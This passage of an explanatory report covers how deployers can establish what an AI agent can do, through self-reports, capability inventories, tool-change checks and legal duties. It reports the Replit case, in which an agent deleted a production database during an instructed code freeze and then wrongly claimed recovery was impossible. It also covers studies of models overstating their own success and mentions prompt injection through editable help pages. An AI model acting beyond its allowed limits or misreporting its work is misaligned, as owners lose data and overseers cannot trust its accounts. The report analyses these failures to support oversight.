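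In 2024, about 50 experts, including election officials, tested five AI models through developer interfaces and rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but pointed out that other products depend on the interfaces.

### The Replit database

Asking a system what it can do would save a deployer a lot of work, but the answer can be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, badly needed to know what a system could do and got a wrong answer when he asked it.

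Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. After nine days of work, during what he called a code freeze, the agent deleted the app's database of business executives' contact details.

When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did it manually, while an interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits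 the company. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation had already described a rollback as undoing database changes too.

Lemkin both overestimated and underestimated the system's protections. He relied on the freeze as a safeguard, but it was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the database. He then had reason to think recovery was impossible when a rollback was available. The second mistake could have done more harm, since someone who believes the data is gone may never try the rollback.

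Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollbacks, and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Unlike the freeze, the separation and the planning mode restrict the agent's permissions.

The agent also gave an account of its own behaviour. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking" and "destroyed months of work", and when asked to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100. But Lemkin had been working with it for nine days, and the data was recovered. Like the confession of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, this account is weak evidence of what happened.

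### What a model's description of itself is based on

Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known about the recovery options. If nothing in the agent's input described the rollback feature, the two explanations may differ little. The model had to produce some answer, and deleted databases can't be recovered on many of the systems that appear in its training text.

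A model can draw on three sources when it describes itself. The first two are its training text, which may include documents about other products and older models, and further training by the provider, which can teach it standard statements about itself. In METR's example, a model with a browser writes that language models can't use the internet, and this mistake probably comes from one of these two sources. The third source is the current input, including the prompt, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. An error in the input will pass into the answer, as when a tool description overstates what the tool can do or when Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access.

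The shop agent's model can't examine the service account, the payment service's rules or the provider's filters unless a tool returns that information. If a manager asks whether it can refund a gift-card order, it will probably answer yes, because the refund tool's description mentions no exception. Its answer is much better evidence of what it can do after a refund has failed, because the payment service's error message is then in its input.

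Shanahan (2022) argues more generally, in *Talking About Large Language Models*, that a bare language model generates likely continuations of text, and that a simple question-answering program built on one has no beliefs about the world or the person asking. On this view, "I can do that" is a sentence that tends to follow a question about ability. This is a good reason not to treat the sentence as testimony, but it may still be informative, because a likely continuation can vary with the facts. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that it does in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*. They asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics and checked whether the models recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models tested showed some awareness of the extent of their knowledge once they were large enough.

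### Models' predictions of their own success

A language model's ability to estimate how much it has stored about a topic is different from its ability to predict whether it will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured the second ability in three experiments.

They first gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks. For each task they asked a model for the probability that it would succeed, without letting it try, and separately had it attempt the task. If *p̂ᵢ* is the estimate for task *i* and *N* is the number of tasks, then

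overconfidence = (1/*N*) Σ *p̂ᵢ* − the share of tasks solved

This was positive for every model. They also measured discrimination, which is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a random task it can solve than to a random task it can't. Guessing gives 0.5, and most models scored higher. Newer and larger models were not generally better on either measure, although the Claude models improved on both.

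If a model's estimates are always 20 points too high but put the tasks in the right order, a deployer can correct them by subtracting 20, but no such correction will help when the order is poor.

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row. It earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline. The researchers chose the tasks so that it would be able to solve half of them on average. A model with a chance *p* of success can expect to earn

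*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

dollars on an offer it accepts. If it estimates *p* at 80% when the true figure is 50%, it expects to make 60 cents and on average makes nothing.

Every model remained overconfident after seeing its own failures, but some learned to be more careful. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, as a perfect predictor would, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5 had mainly become more reluctant to accept work and was no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of whether they would succeed, so the main problem was the estimates. Real work may be harder to judge than these offers, because the researchers mostly used tasks that either all or none of the models they first tested could solve.

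In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software repairs and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. So when an agent reports halfway through a job that things are going well, that report may be less reliable than its estimate at the start.

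The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. In the first two experiments, the models ran with reasoning turned off, because a model that can reason could solve the task while deciding how hard it is. Barkan and colleagues didn't ask human programmers the same questions, and many of them are overconfident too.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the question in their title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In a test they describe, agents tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

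### One model exploring another

A tester can have one model invent tasks and see which of them the model under test completes, rather than asking that model what it can do. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the model that proposes the tasks the scientist and the one that attempts them the subject. GPT-4o played both roles in their main study. In 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 tasks (about 27%) that counted as interestingly new. These fell into 25 clusters, including puzzles, debugging, advanced mathematics and the interpretation of legal texts. Lu, Hu and Clune also ran the method with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama3-8B, in different pairings.

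This is much better evidence than a self-description, because the subject has to do the task. It can reveal both abilities that nobody had thought of and failures at tasks that everybody took for granted. But the search covers only what the scientist proposes, and a model that explores itself may leave out the same things it would leave out of a self-description. The 1,330 tasks also don't show how much of GPT-4o's ability the search missed, since nobody has a complete list of its abilities to compare them with.

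The managers could use this method on a test copy of the shop agent. Within the first few rounds, a scientist that read the tool descriptions might propose cancelling an order.

### Leads and tests

A model's statements about itself can still suggest what to test. If the managers ask the agent for every way it could cancel an order, and it describes a command that the lookup tool might pass on, they can try that command on the copy, whether or not the agent knew it would work. A denial is less useful because it gives them nothing to try.

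A model's claim that it can do a task is weaker evidence the more often it makes the same claim about tasks it can't do. Suppose a model claims to be able to do 90% of the tasks it can do and 80% of those it can't, and managers think there is a 50% chance that it can do a given task. If it says it can, that probability rises to 53%. If it wrongly claimed only 20% of the tasks it can't do, the probability would rise to 82%. Managers can estimate both rates by asking the model about tasks they already know it can or can't do.

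Missing abilities are easier to look for than hidden ones, because the deployer already holds the belief to check. The managers can list everything their service relies on and try each item. For the gift card, one rejected refund and its error message will probably be enough to show that the ability is missing. Showing that an ability is reliable takes longer. If the managers want 95% confidence that refunds work at least 95% of the time, they need 59 successes in a row, by the same calculation as for a run of failures. For 99% reliability with the same confidence, they need 299.

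A safeguard that doesn't work may look the same as one that does until somebody triggers it. Before the database held any data that mattered, Lemkin could have tested the freeze by asking the agent to change a dummy record during it, and tested the rollback by deleting that record and restoring it.

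## Inventories of capabilities, and how they go out of date

A test result helps only the people who know about it, and only until the system changes. At OpenAI, some staff saw agents use the internet, and six weeks later colleagues who didn't know this restarted the evaluations. A *capability inventory* is a maintained record of what a deployed system can do, how it does it, and how people know this.

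For each system, the inventory should list the model's exact version, the tools, the credentials and what each one allows, the network connections, and the data the system can read or change. It should also list the combinations judged dangerous, which abilities have been tested and how, the owner, and the date of the last check.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes a similar record with seven sections. Each record covers one agent in one workflow, so an agent used in two workflows needs two records. The record is meant to capture both what the agent can do and what the organisation has authorised it to do, but most of the sections concern authorisation. A shop might therefore list cancelling orders as prohibited without learning that its agent can cancel them.

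An inventory also needs a way to mark abilities that nobody has tested, because a blank cell could mean either that the agent can't do something or that nobody has checked. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation has the safeguards that an agent needs. It distinguishes safeguards that are absent from those that are "not yet demonstrated", meaning that they exist but nobody has evaluated them. The same label is useful for an agent's untested abilities.

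### An entry for the shop agent

Suppose the managers and their database administrator spend a day checking the shop agent, mostly on a copy of the order database with the same permissions. Their entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry | How the shop knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's version of 14 September 2026, fixed until the shop changes it | Agent's configuration |
| Tools | Order lookup, which passes any command to the database; refunds of up to £50 per call, with no limit on calls; help-page search | Read the code and sent test commands |
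| Credentials | Inherited service account: can read, change and cancel every order, but can't change prices, create accounts or alter permissions. Payment key: can only make refunds | Permission settings in the database and the payment service |
| Network paths | Order database, payment service, help pages, and the model's provider, which receives every conversation. No other path found | Tried to load an outside web page from the tools' machine, which failed |
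| Data it can read | Every customer's name, address and orders; help pages, which all office staff can edit | Looked up a dummy order from another customer's login |
| Data it can change | Any field of any order, including its status and comments | Changed a dummy order on the copy |
| Effects through other programs | Marking an order "paid" makes the warehouse send the goods | Asked the warehouse which fields its program reads |
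| Dangerous combinations | Reading any record and replying to a customer, which can disclose an address; repeated refunds, which can reach £10,000 in under four minutes | Went through the tools alone, in pairs and repeated |
| Abilities tested | Cancelling an order through the lookup tool: works. Cancelling another customer's order when a customer asks: 0 of 50 attempts, so the rate could still be 5.8%. Refunding a gift-card order: the payment service refuses | Direct command and 50 trial conversations on the copy; one attempted refund |
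| Not yet tested | Partial refunds; requests in languages other than English | |
| Owner | Head of customer service; the database administrator checks the credentials | |
| Last check | 2 December 2026. Next check by 2 March 2027, or sooner after a change | |

The managers' original list had one item for each of the three tools, and the entry shows that every item was wrong or incomplete. "Look up orders" didn't mention that the agent can also look up other customers' orders, cancel orders and have goods sent. "Issue refunds of up to £50" was wrong because the agent can pay out far more than £50 in total but can't refund a gift-card order at all. "Search help pages" described the action correctly but omitted that whatever the agent finds goes into the model's input, so anyone in the office can add instructions to that input by editing a page. The list also left out replying to customers.

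The last column, for evidence, helps prevent an inventory from only repeating what people already believe. If Crane had written one for PocketOS from memory, he would have listed the token that led to the damage as a key for managing domain names. The evidence column would have prompted someone to ask how he knew that the token could do nothing else.

### Four ways of filling it in

No single method would have produced the whole entry:

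| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading configuration | The model version, the tool list, the prompt and the intended connections | Code that does more than its description, forgotten keys, and settings that the software doesn't apply |
| Querying identity systems | Accounts and keys, and what each may do | Keys issued by other companies, and effects through other programs |
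| Watching actual calls | Actions that the agent has taken, including unexpected ones | Actions that it could take but hasn't |
| Probing from inside the environment | What works in practice, including open connections and broken safeguards | Anything that the tester doesn't try |

For the shop, reading the configuration would reveal the three tools and little else. The database's permission settings would show the right to cancel orders. The logs would show failed gift-card refunds but no cancellations. Sending a cancel command from inside would prove that cancelling works, but somebody would also have to watch the warehouse to learn what its program does with the order database.

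Watching calls also requires knowing who made them. In a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. The percentage is weak evidence, because Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the 228 respondents were IT and security professionals. But the difficulty is real wherever an agent works under an employee's login. Logs should also come from the program that carried out the action. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of it. In their fictional bank, an agent's log entry reading "payment sent" counts only after someone has matched it to the payment system's result.

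Probing a tool can reveal behaviour that its description leaves out, but the results depend on the choice of probes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's answers to a set of test inputs when a company approves the tool. It later resends a random selection of those inputs and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. One experiment covered ten tools whose behaviour had changed while their descriptions stayed the same. With 64 probes, an exact comparison caught all eight changes that any of the recorded inputs could trigger. The other two tools passed every time because no recorded input reached the part that had changed. The method also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while sending a copy of the data elsewhere.

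### Access granted and access used

*Granted* access is everything a credential allows, and *used* access is the part that appears in the logs. The shop agent's service account can read, change and cancel any order, but after 40,000 conversations the logs might contain only reads.

Comparing the two is a good way to find permissions to remove, in keeping with least privilege, but it can also flag necessary permissions that are rarely used. If the shop needs a permission on one random day each year, there is only about a 25% chance that 90 days of logs will include its use. Someone should ask what a permission is for before removing it.

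A more serious mistake is to fill the inventory from the logs alone, which would leave out actions the system can take but hasn't yet, such as cancelling orders. The inventory has to start from the access the system has been granted and add the effects that reach beyond it, such as the warehouse sending goods. It is still worth checking against the logs, because any logged action missing from the inventory means the inventory is incomplete.

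### Listing capabilities or tools

In the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, Khoo and colleagues argue for listing an agent's capabilities instead of its tools. They give three reasons:

- Many tools do the same job, and one tool can do several. They name four interchangeable services for searching the web. Separate rules for each tool would be too detailed and would soon be obsolete.
- An organisation can examine systems with more capabilities more closely and let simple ones through quickly. In their examples, a research assistant with three capabilities has 38 risks to assess, while a system with seven that builds web apps has 48.
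- People without technical training understand actions more easily than the names of connectors, so they can help judge what matters in their own work.

The framework has 13 capabilities in three groups: cognitive ones such as planning, interaction ones such as business transactions, and operational ones such as running code. Developers declare their system's capabilities on a simple form, and a central team audits the forms.

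These are good reasons for a large organisation that has to compare hundreds of agents, but the broad categories leave out information that a deployer needs. The shop agent's form would include "File & Data Management", which covers reading, changing and updating data. The label would be the same whether the lookup tool could only read one customer's order or could cancel every customer's. The managers could fill in the form correctly and still not know that their agent cancels orders.

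A list of capabilities is also harder to act on. Nobody can revoke "business transactions" without finding the payment key behind it, and the phrase has no version number to show a change. Khoo and colleagues count risks from combinations of capabilities among those that may remain after controls are in place, so the combinations need a separate check. The shop's entry avoids some of these problems by listing specific actions with the tool and credential for each. A larger organisation could add the framework's 13 headings to compare systems.

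### What developers disclose

Deployers can inspect their own credentials, but they depend on the developer for much of what they know about the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, using public information as of 31 December 2025. It has eight safety fields for each agent, on matters such as safeguards, isolation and testing, and 135 of the 240 fields had no public information. The share without public information was highest, at 66%, for the platforms that companies use to build agents.

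Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own *system cards*, which are published accounts of testing and safeguards. For the other agents, a deployer might find a report on the underlying model, but it wouldn't cover what the model can do with the product's tools and memory. The researchers didn't test the agents, and a company may tell paying customers more than it publishes. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

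The index's account of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, shows how knowledge is divided between a platform developer who can't foresee every use and a business that deploys an agent but can't inspect the model. Breeze also selects the model automatically, so a customer might be unable to fill in the first row of the shop's entry or notice when it changes.

### Agents missing from the list

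An inventory can also leave out entire systems. Employees can now build agents with office software or a short script, and an unregistered agent may still access company data through its creator's login.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many organisations keep capability inventories, and the nearest evidence comes from industry surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations surveyed claimed high visibility into their agents, yet 82% had found at least one agent in the past year that their security or IT staff hadn't known about. These agents were most often found in internal scripts, AI platforms, software subscriptions with built-in automation, and developers' own workflows. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement (2026) adds that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

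The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses that Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, financed this survey and helped write the questionnaire, which received 418 responses. The announcement also overstates the main result by reporting that 82% of organisations *have* unknown agents, when the question was whether they had discovered one. An organisation that searches carefully will discover more, so the two percentages don't strictly conflict. The survey suggests that unregistered agents are common, but it doesn't establish how common, and it didn't measure whether organisations knew what their registered agents could do.

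The World Economic Forum suggests bringing an employee's agent into the formal process when the agent starts to use company systems, serves several teams, or takes actions with significant consequences. This leaves people free to experiment, but it relies on the employee to notice when the agent meets one of these conditions. Searching for the credentials that such agents use would find some of the agents that nobody reports.

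### Old keys that opened a new service

An entry can be right when somebody writes it and become wrong without anyone touching the system. In February 2026, Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, described how this had happened to keys for Google's services:

1. A developer created a key for Google Maps and put it in the public code of a web page, as Google's instructions directed. The key identified the project for billing and gave no access to private data.
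2. Later, perhaps years later, a colleague enabled Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same Google Cloud project, for example to try out a prototype.
3. If the key had no restrictions, which was the default for new keys, it now worked for Gemini too. Anyone who copied it from the web page could read files that the company had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges. Google sent no warning.

Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys. The company searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Google itself had published one of the affected keys on a product's website by February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. The keys all gave access, but Leon doesn't claim that all were misused.

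Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own sites, and in January 2026 it classified the problem as a privilege escalation. Google (2026) confirms that Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key altogether by September. It also relays developers' reports of large bills, including one for $82,000 in 48 hours. That developer described a stolen Gemini key, so the case may not have involved an old Maps key.

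Before June, a company's inventory might have listed its Maps key as public and harmless. Neither the key nor the web page had changed since, and the logs would have looked normal because the owner had never used the key for Gemini. Only rechecking what the key allowed, or trying it with Gemini, would have revealed the new access.

Even an up-to-date inventory can be confusing. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong* (2026), a developer described getting a warning from Google about an unrestricted key. The developer checked every project in the console, then had Claude search with Google's command-line program, and found no such key. Another participant replied that a key counts as unrestricted if it allows any service besides Gemini. The developer had thought the word meant a key with no limits on services. The thread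 doesn't settle which reading was right. A deployer who queries an identity system should therefore record which services each key allows rather than copy the label "restricted".

### Tools that change after approval

A company that approves a tool from the official MCP registry may later be running something else. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions. 40.6% had a "silent" change, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of the silent changes were probably harmless, since most were rewritten descriptions.

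More worryingly, 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host. An agent already connected to one of them could start sending its requests to another company's computer, and MCP doesn't notify the user. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The 51.1% is a share only of servers that published at least two versions. About 21% of all servers in the registry had changed. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found a similar share, with about a quarter of servers changing. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

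This concentration matters for deciding how often to check. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If the changes fell on servers at random, the share with at least one change after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Just 3.3% changed their description in that time.

Bharti found that rechecking only the servers with a history of changes works badly for descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, since most of those had no earlier description change. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its *hash* changes and occasionally checking every entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any edit to the text produces a different one.

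Neither Kraishan nor Bharti could see the most important changes, those to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store the definitions of a server's tools. A deployer can detect changed definitions by requesting the tool list from each of its own servers and comparing the list's hash with that of the approved list. Even that wouldn't reveal new code behind the same definition. Chen and colleagues probed 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks, with the versions fixed, and 7 of the tools began to give different answers. Three of these changed after the same version was reinstalled, perhaps because other software they relied on had been updated.

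### Changes that should trigger a check

Cuneo and colleagues call for reassessment after changes to an agent's behaviour, cost, data, model, tools, dependencies, scale or authority, or to the obligations that apply to it. They want the check to target what the change affects. For the shop, that might mean:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | The tested abilities, including those that the shop relies on |
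| A tool is new, or its code, definition or address has changed | That tool, and its combinations with the others |
| A credential has new permissions, or someone enables a new service in the same account | Everything that the credential opens |
| A supplier adds a feature or changes a default | The settings, tools and data that the feature can use |
| A new machine or network setting | The network paths, by trying them |
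| Another program starts to use the order database | Effects through that program |
| An incident, or an action in the logs that the entry doesn't include | The row that should have predicted it |

If the shop adds a tool that emails receipts to any address, for instance, the managers need to check what the email tool can do together with the lookup tool, but they don't need to repeat their gift-card test.

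This list works only for changes that somebody notices. A customer of a platform that selects models automatically may never learn that the model has changed, and the owners of the Google keys had no reason to think about Maps when a colleague turned on Gemini. The shop therefore also needs regular checks. Running the same small set of tests every week could reveal a new model if the results change. Exporting each credential's permissions on the same schedule would catch new powers.

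### The danger of paperwork

Many companies already have registers that people fill in once, to get a project approved, and never open again. An inventory could be neglected in the same way, and it might then do harm because a manager who sees a completed entry may stop asking questions. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their method in practice and that keeping assessments current takes resources. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent human checks can turn into "routine approvals", yet its playbook has seven sections, three phases and a formal gate at the end of each. There is no good evidence yet that organisations with such records have fewer incidents.

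Keeping up with changes may take less work than it sounds. At Bharti's average rate, a company that uses 20 servers from the registry could expect two or three of their entries to change in a month, usually including no more than one description. The servers it chose might change more often than average, and the estimate leaves out changes to the tools themselves. But software can compare the hashes, export the permissions and try to load an outside page every night. It can also block any tool that no longer matches the inventory until somebody has looked at it.

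People still have to judge which combinations of capabilities are dangerous and find out what other programs do with the data. The amount of this work should depend on what the system can affect. An assistant that summarises meeting notes and has no tools may need an inventory of only a few lines.

Removing access also shortens the inventory. If the shop limits the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders and removes the service account's permission to change orders, the managers will have to test the new restrictions once but will then have far less to keep up to date.

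## Who is responsible for knowing what a system can do

The managers filled in most of the shop's inventory themselves, but no single organisation can see everything that determines what the agent can do. The model's provider has tested the model but has never heard of the shop's service account. The shop can look up what that account allows, but it can't examine the model except by sending it text. Other parties hold further pieces:

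| What somebody has to know | Who can find out most easily | What that party usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do at its best | The provider, which can fine-tune the model and pay for long tests | The tools and accounts that customers will connect |
| What a tool's code does | The tool's developer | The credential that the tool will run with |
| What the credentials and network allow | The deployer's administrators | What the model could do with that access |
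| What other programs do with the agent's output | The staff who run those programs | That an agent now writes to the same database |

Each company in a supply chain sees the companies it deals with directly and little beyond them, so neither the producer nor the deployer has all the knowledge and control it needs. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who call this an "accountability horizon". Expert companies have this problem too. For example, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a specialist contractor left test machines online.

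### The case for assessing the whole system

Riegler and colleagues write about AI systems that find and exploit software flaws, but most of their argument applies to other systems too:

1. What a system can do depends on the model together with its harness, the software and tools around the model.
2. The duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls its behaviour and can foresee what it will do.
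3. The party that assembles the harness has this control and foresight.
4. The model's provider can't do the assessment alone, because its tests give only a lower bound on what other people could get the model to do.
5. The assembler should therefore carry at least part of the duty.

For the first premise, the researchers ran an experiment with a small model of 1.2 billion parameters and a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. With a full set of conventional scanning and testing tools around the model, the system found all nine. When they removed the handmade parts, the model pointed to two of the flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws. They acknowledge that the full system's perfect score is poor evidence of how it would do on other software, because they had revised it repeatedly against these same nine flaws.

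In a comparison called AgentFlow, success rates with a single model ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. METR found much smaller differences when it compared its own scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, perhaps because all of those were well made. The size of the effect therefore varies, but it is hard to dispute that what a system can do depends on more than its model, since even the best model can't cancel an order through an account that rejects the command.

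Existing law supports the second premise. Riegler and colleagues point to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they build into a product, including free software. Similarly, under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies the modified product.

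The third premise is less certain for the shop, because nobody there chose what the inherited account could do. But the managers could have found this out by checking the database's settings. If foresight covered only what a company already knew, it could avoid the duty by not checking.

Riegler and colleagues draw a modest conclusion. They want the duty to cover people who produce or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, integrators and buyers' testers, and they leave it to regulators to decide who pays when a system causes harm.

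They also concede that their fourth premise supports a rival policy. If a provider can't tell what others will get out of a model, restricting access to it is a reasonable precaution. They consider such restrictions necessary but insufficient. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak had added.

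A deployer can take the same precaution on a smaller scale, as the shop would by removing the cancel command from its service account.

On this view, a provider still owes its customers and the public three things:

- It should publish its test results as lower bounds and disclose how it ran the tests.
- It should keep monitoring models that it runs on its own computers, where it can see how people use them.
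- It should test a model thoroughly before releasing the weights, because it can't control the model afterwards.

Knowing how the provider tested its model would help the shop most. A manager who knows that the model was tested without tools is less likely to assume that the result shows the limit of what an agent with three tools can do. Riegler and colleagues add that independent testers need funding and access, because no provider can try everything that others will.

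### Deployers who lack the skill to test

Many deployers would struggle to make such an assessment. Riegler and colleagues note that organisations have no standard way to evaluate how well the models they buy resist attack, and their own system took months of specialist work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states that most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and that most of those are very small. The Act used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff had enough "AI literacy". The amendment requires them only to take measures to support it, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies.

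Access is a separate obstacle, since a customer usually can't fine-tune the model or inspect the provider's filters.

There are good reasons not to expect a shop to measure a model's best performance, but they do much less to excuse it from checking the agent's credentials. An administrator who knows nothing about AI can see from the settings of the agent's service account that it is allowed to cancel orders. If a small shop has no administrator, whoever connected the agent to the database can list what the account allows.

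The hardest responsibility to assign is knowing how a particular model behaves with particular tools. A shop that gives a model an order-lookup tool can run 50 trial conversations, but it probably can't afford the thousands it would need to rule out rare failures. A supplier that sells the same tool to 5,000 shops could run those trials once and share the results. Each shop would then need to check only what differs in its own set-up, mainly the accounts and the other programs that use its database.

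### Legal and official requirements

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and others are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. An agent that looks up orders and makes refunds is on neither list, so the first three rows of the table wouldn't bind the shop even then. The last column asks whether each rule would have made somebody find the inherited account if it had applied:

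| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies from | Would somebody have had to find the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the provider set up the account |
| AI Act, Article 26: duties of deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 25: modified systems | Companies that rebrand or substantially modify a high-risk system, or turn another system into one | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, as part of their duties as the new provider |
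| AI Act, Article 53: information for companies that build on a model | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | No |
| EU code of practice: elicitation | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Voluntary | No |
| US risk management framework: inventories | Any organisation | Voluntary, since 2023 | No, a list of systems would be enough |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary, since January 2026 | Yes, in effect |

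Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use of high-risk AI systems to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information", including the system's capabilities and limitations. But a provider can't describe an account that a customer connects to the product after buying it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow those instructions, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and must report the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A deployer could do all of this and still learn only about abilities that the instructions describe or the system has already used. The shop agent had never cancelled an order in 40,000 conversations,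 so its logs would have contained no evidence that it could.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act comes closer to assigning this responsibility. A company that adapts the shop's agent to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess foreseeable risks and test for them. The Act doesn't tell anyone to examine the agent's credentials, but a competent assessment should find an inherited account that lets the agent alter applicants' records.

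The July 2026 amendment also requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing. National authorities will be able to fine providers that don't comply. But an original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so one sentence in the terms of sale may be enough to avoid the duty.

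Riegler and colleagues argue that the Act has no clear category for someone who assembles a harness. The European Commission's guidance counts a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that trained the original, and building a harness uses no training computation. They also suggest that a company's internal use of a harness may never trigger a provider's duties. That is doubtful for most deployers, because the Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use. A shop that assembled its own agent is probably both its provider and its deployer.

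This makes little practical difference while the agent isn't high-risk. As provider, the shop must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, under transparency rules that the European Commission has applied since 2 August 2026. Those rules don't require the shop to find out what the agent can do.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. The Commission has been able to enforce these providers' duties since August 2026. The code of practice also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for systemic risks. They must adjust the computing budget, scaffolding and tools, and match the tools the model is likely to have in use. Such tests might show that a model can write a command to cancel an order, but they would not show whether a particular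 shop's database will accept it.

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems and resource it according to their risk priorities. The shop could meet that recommendation by listing its agent in one line, without mentioning the account. A February 2026 NIST concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents is more relevant. It invites comments on how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, but it imposes no requirements.

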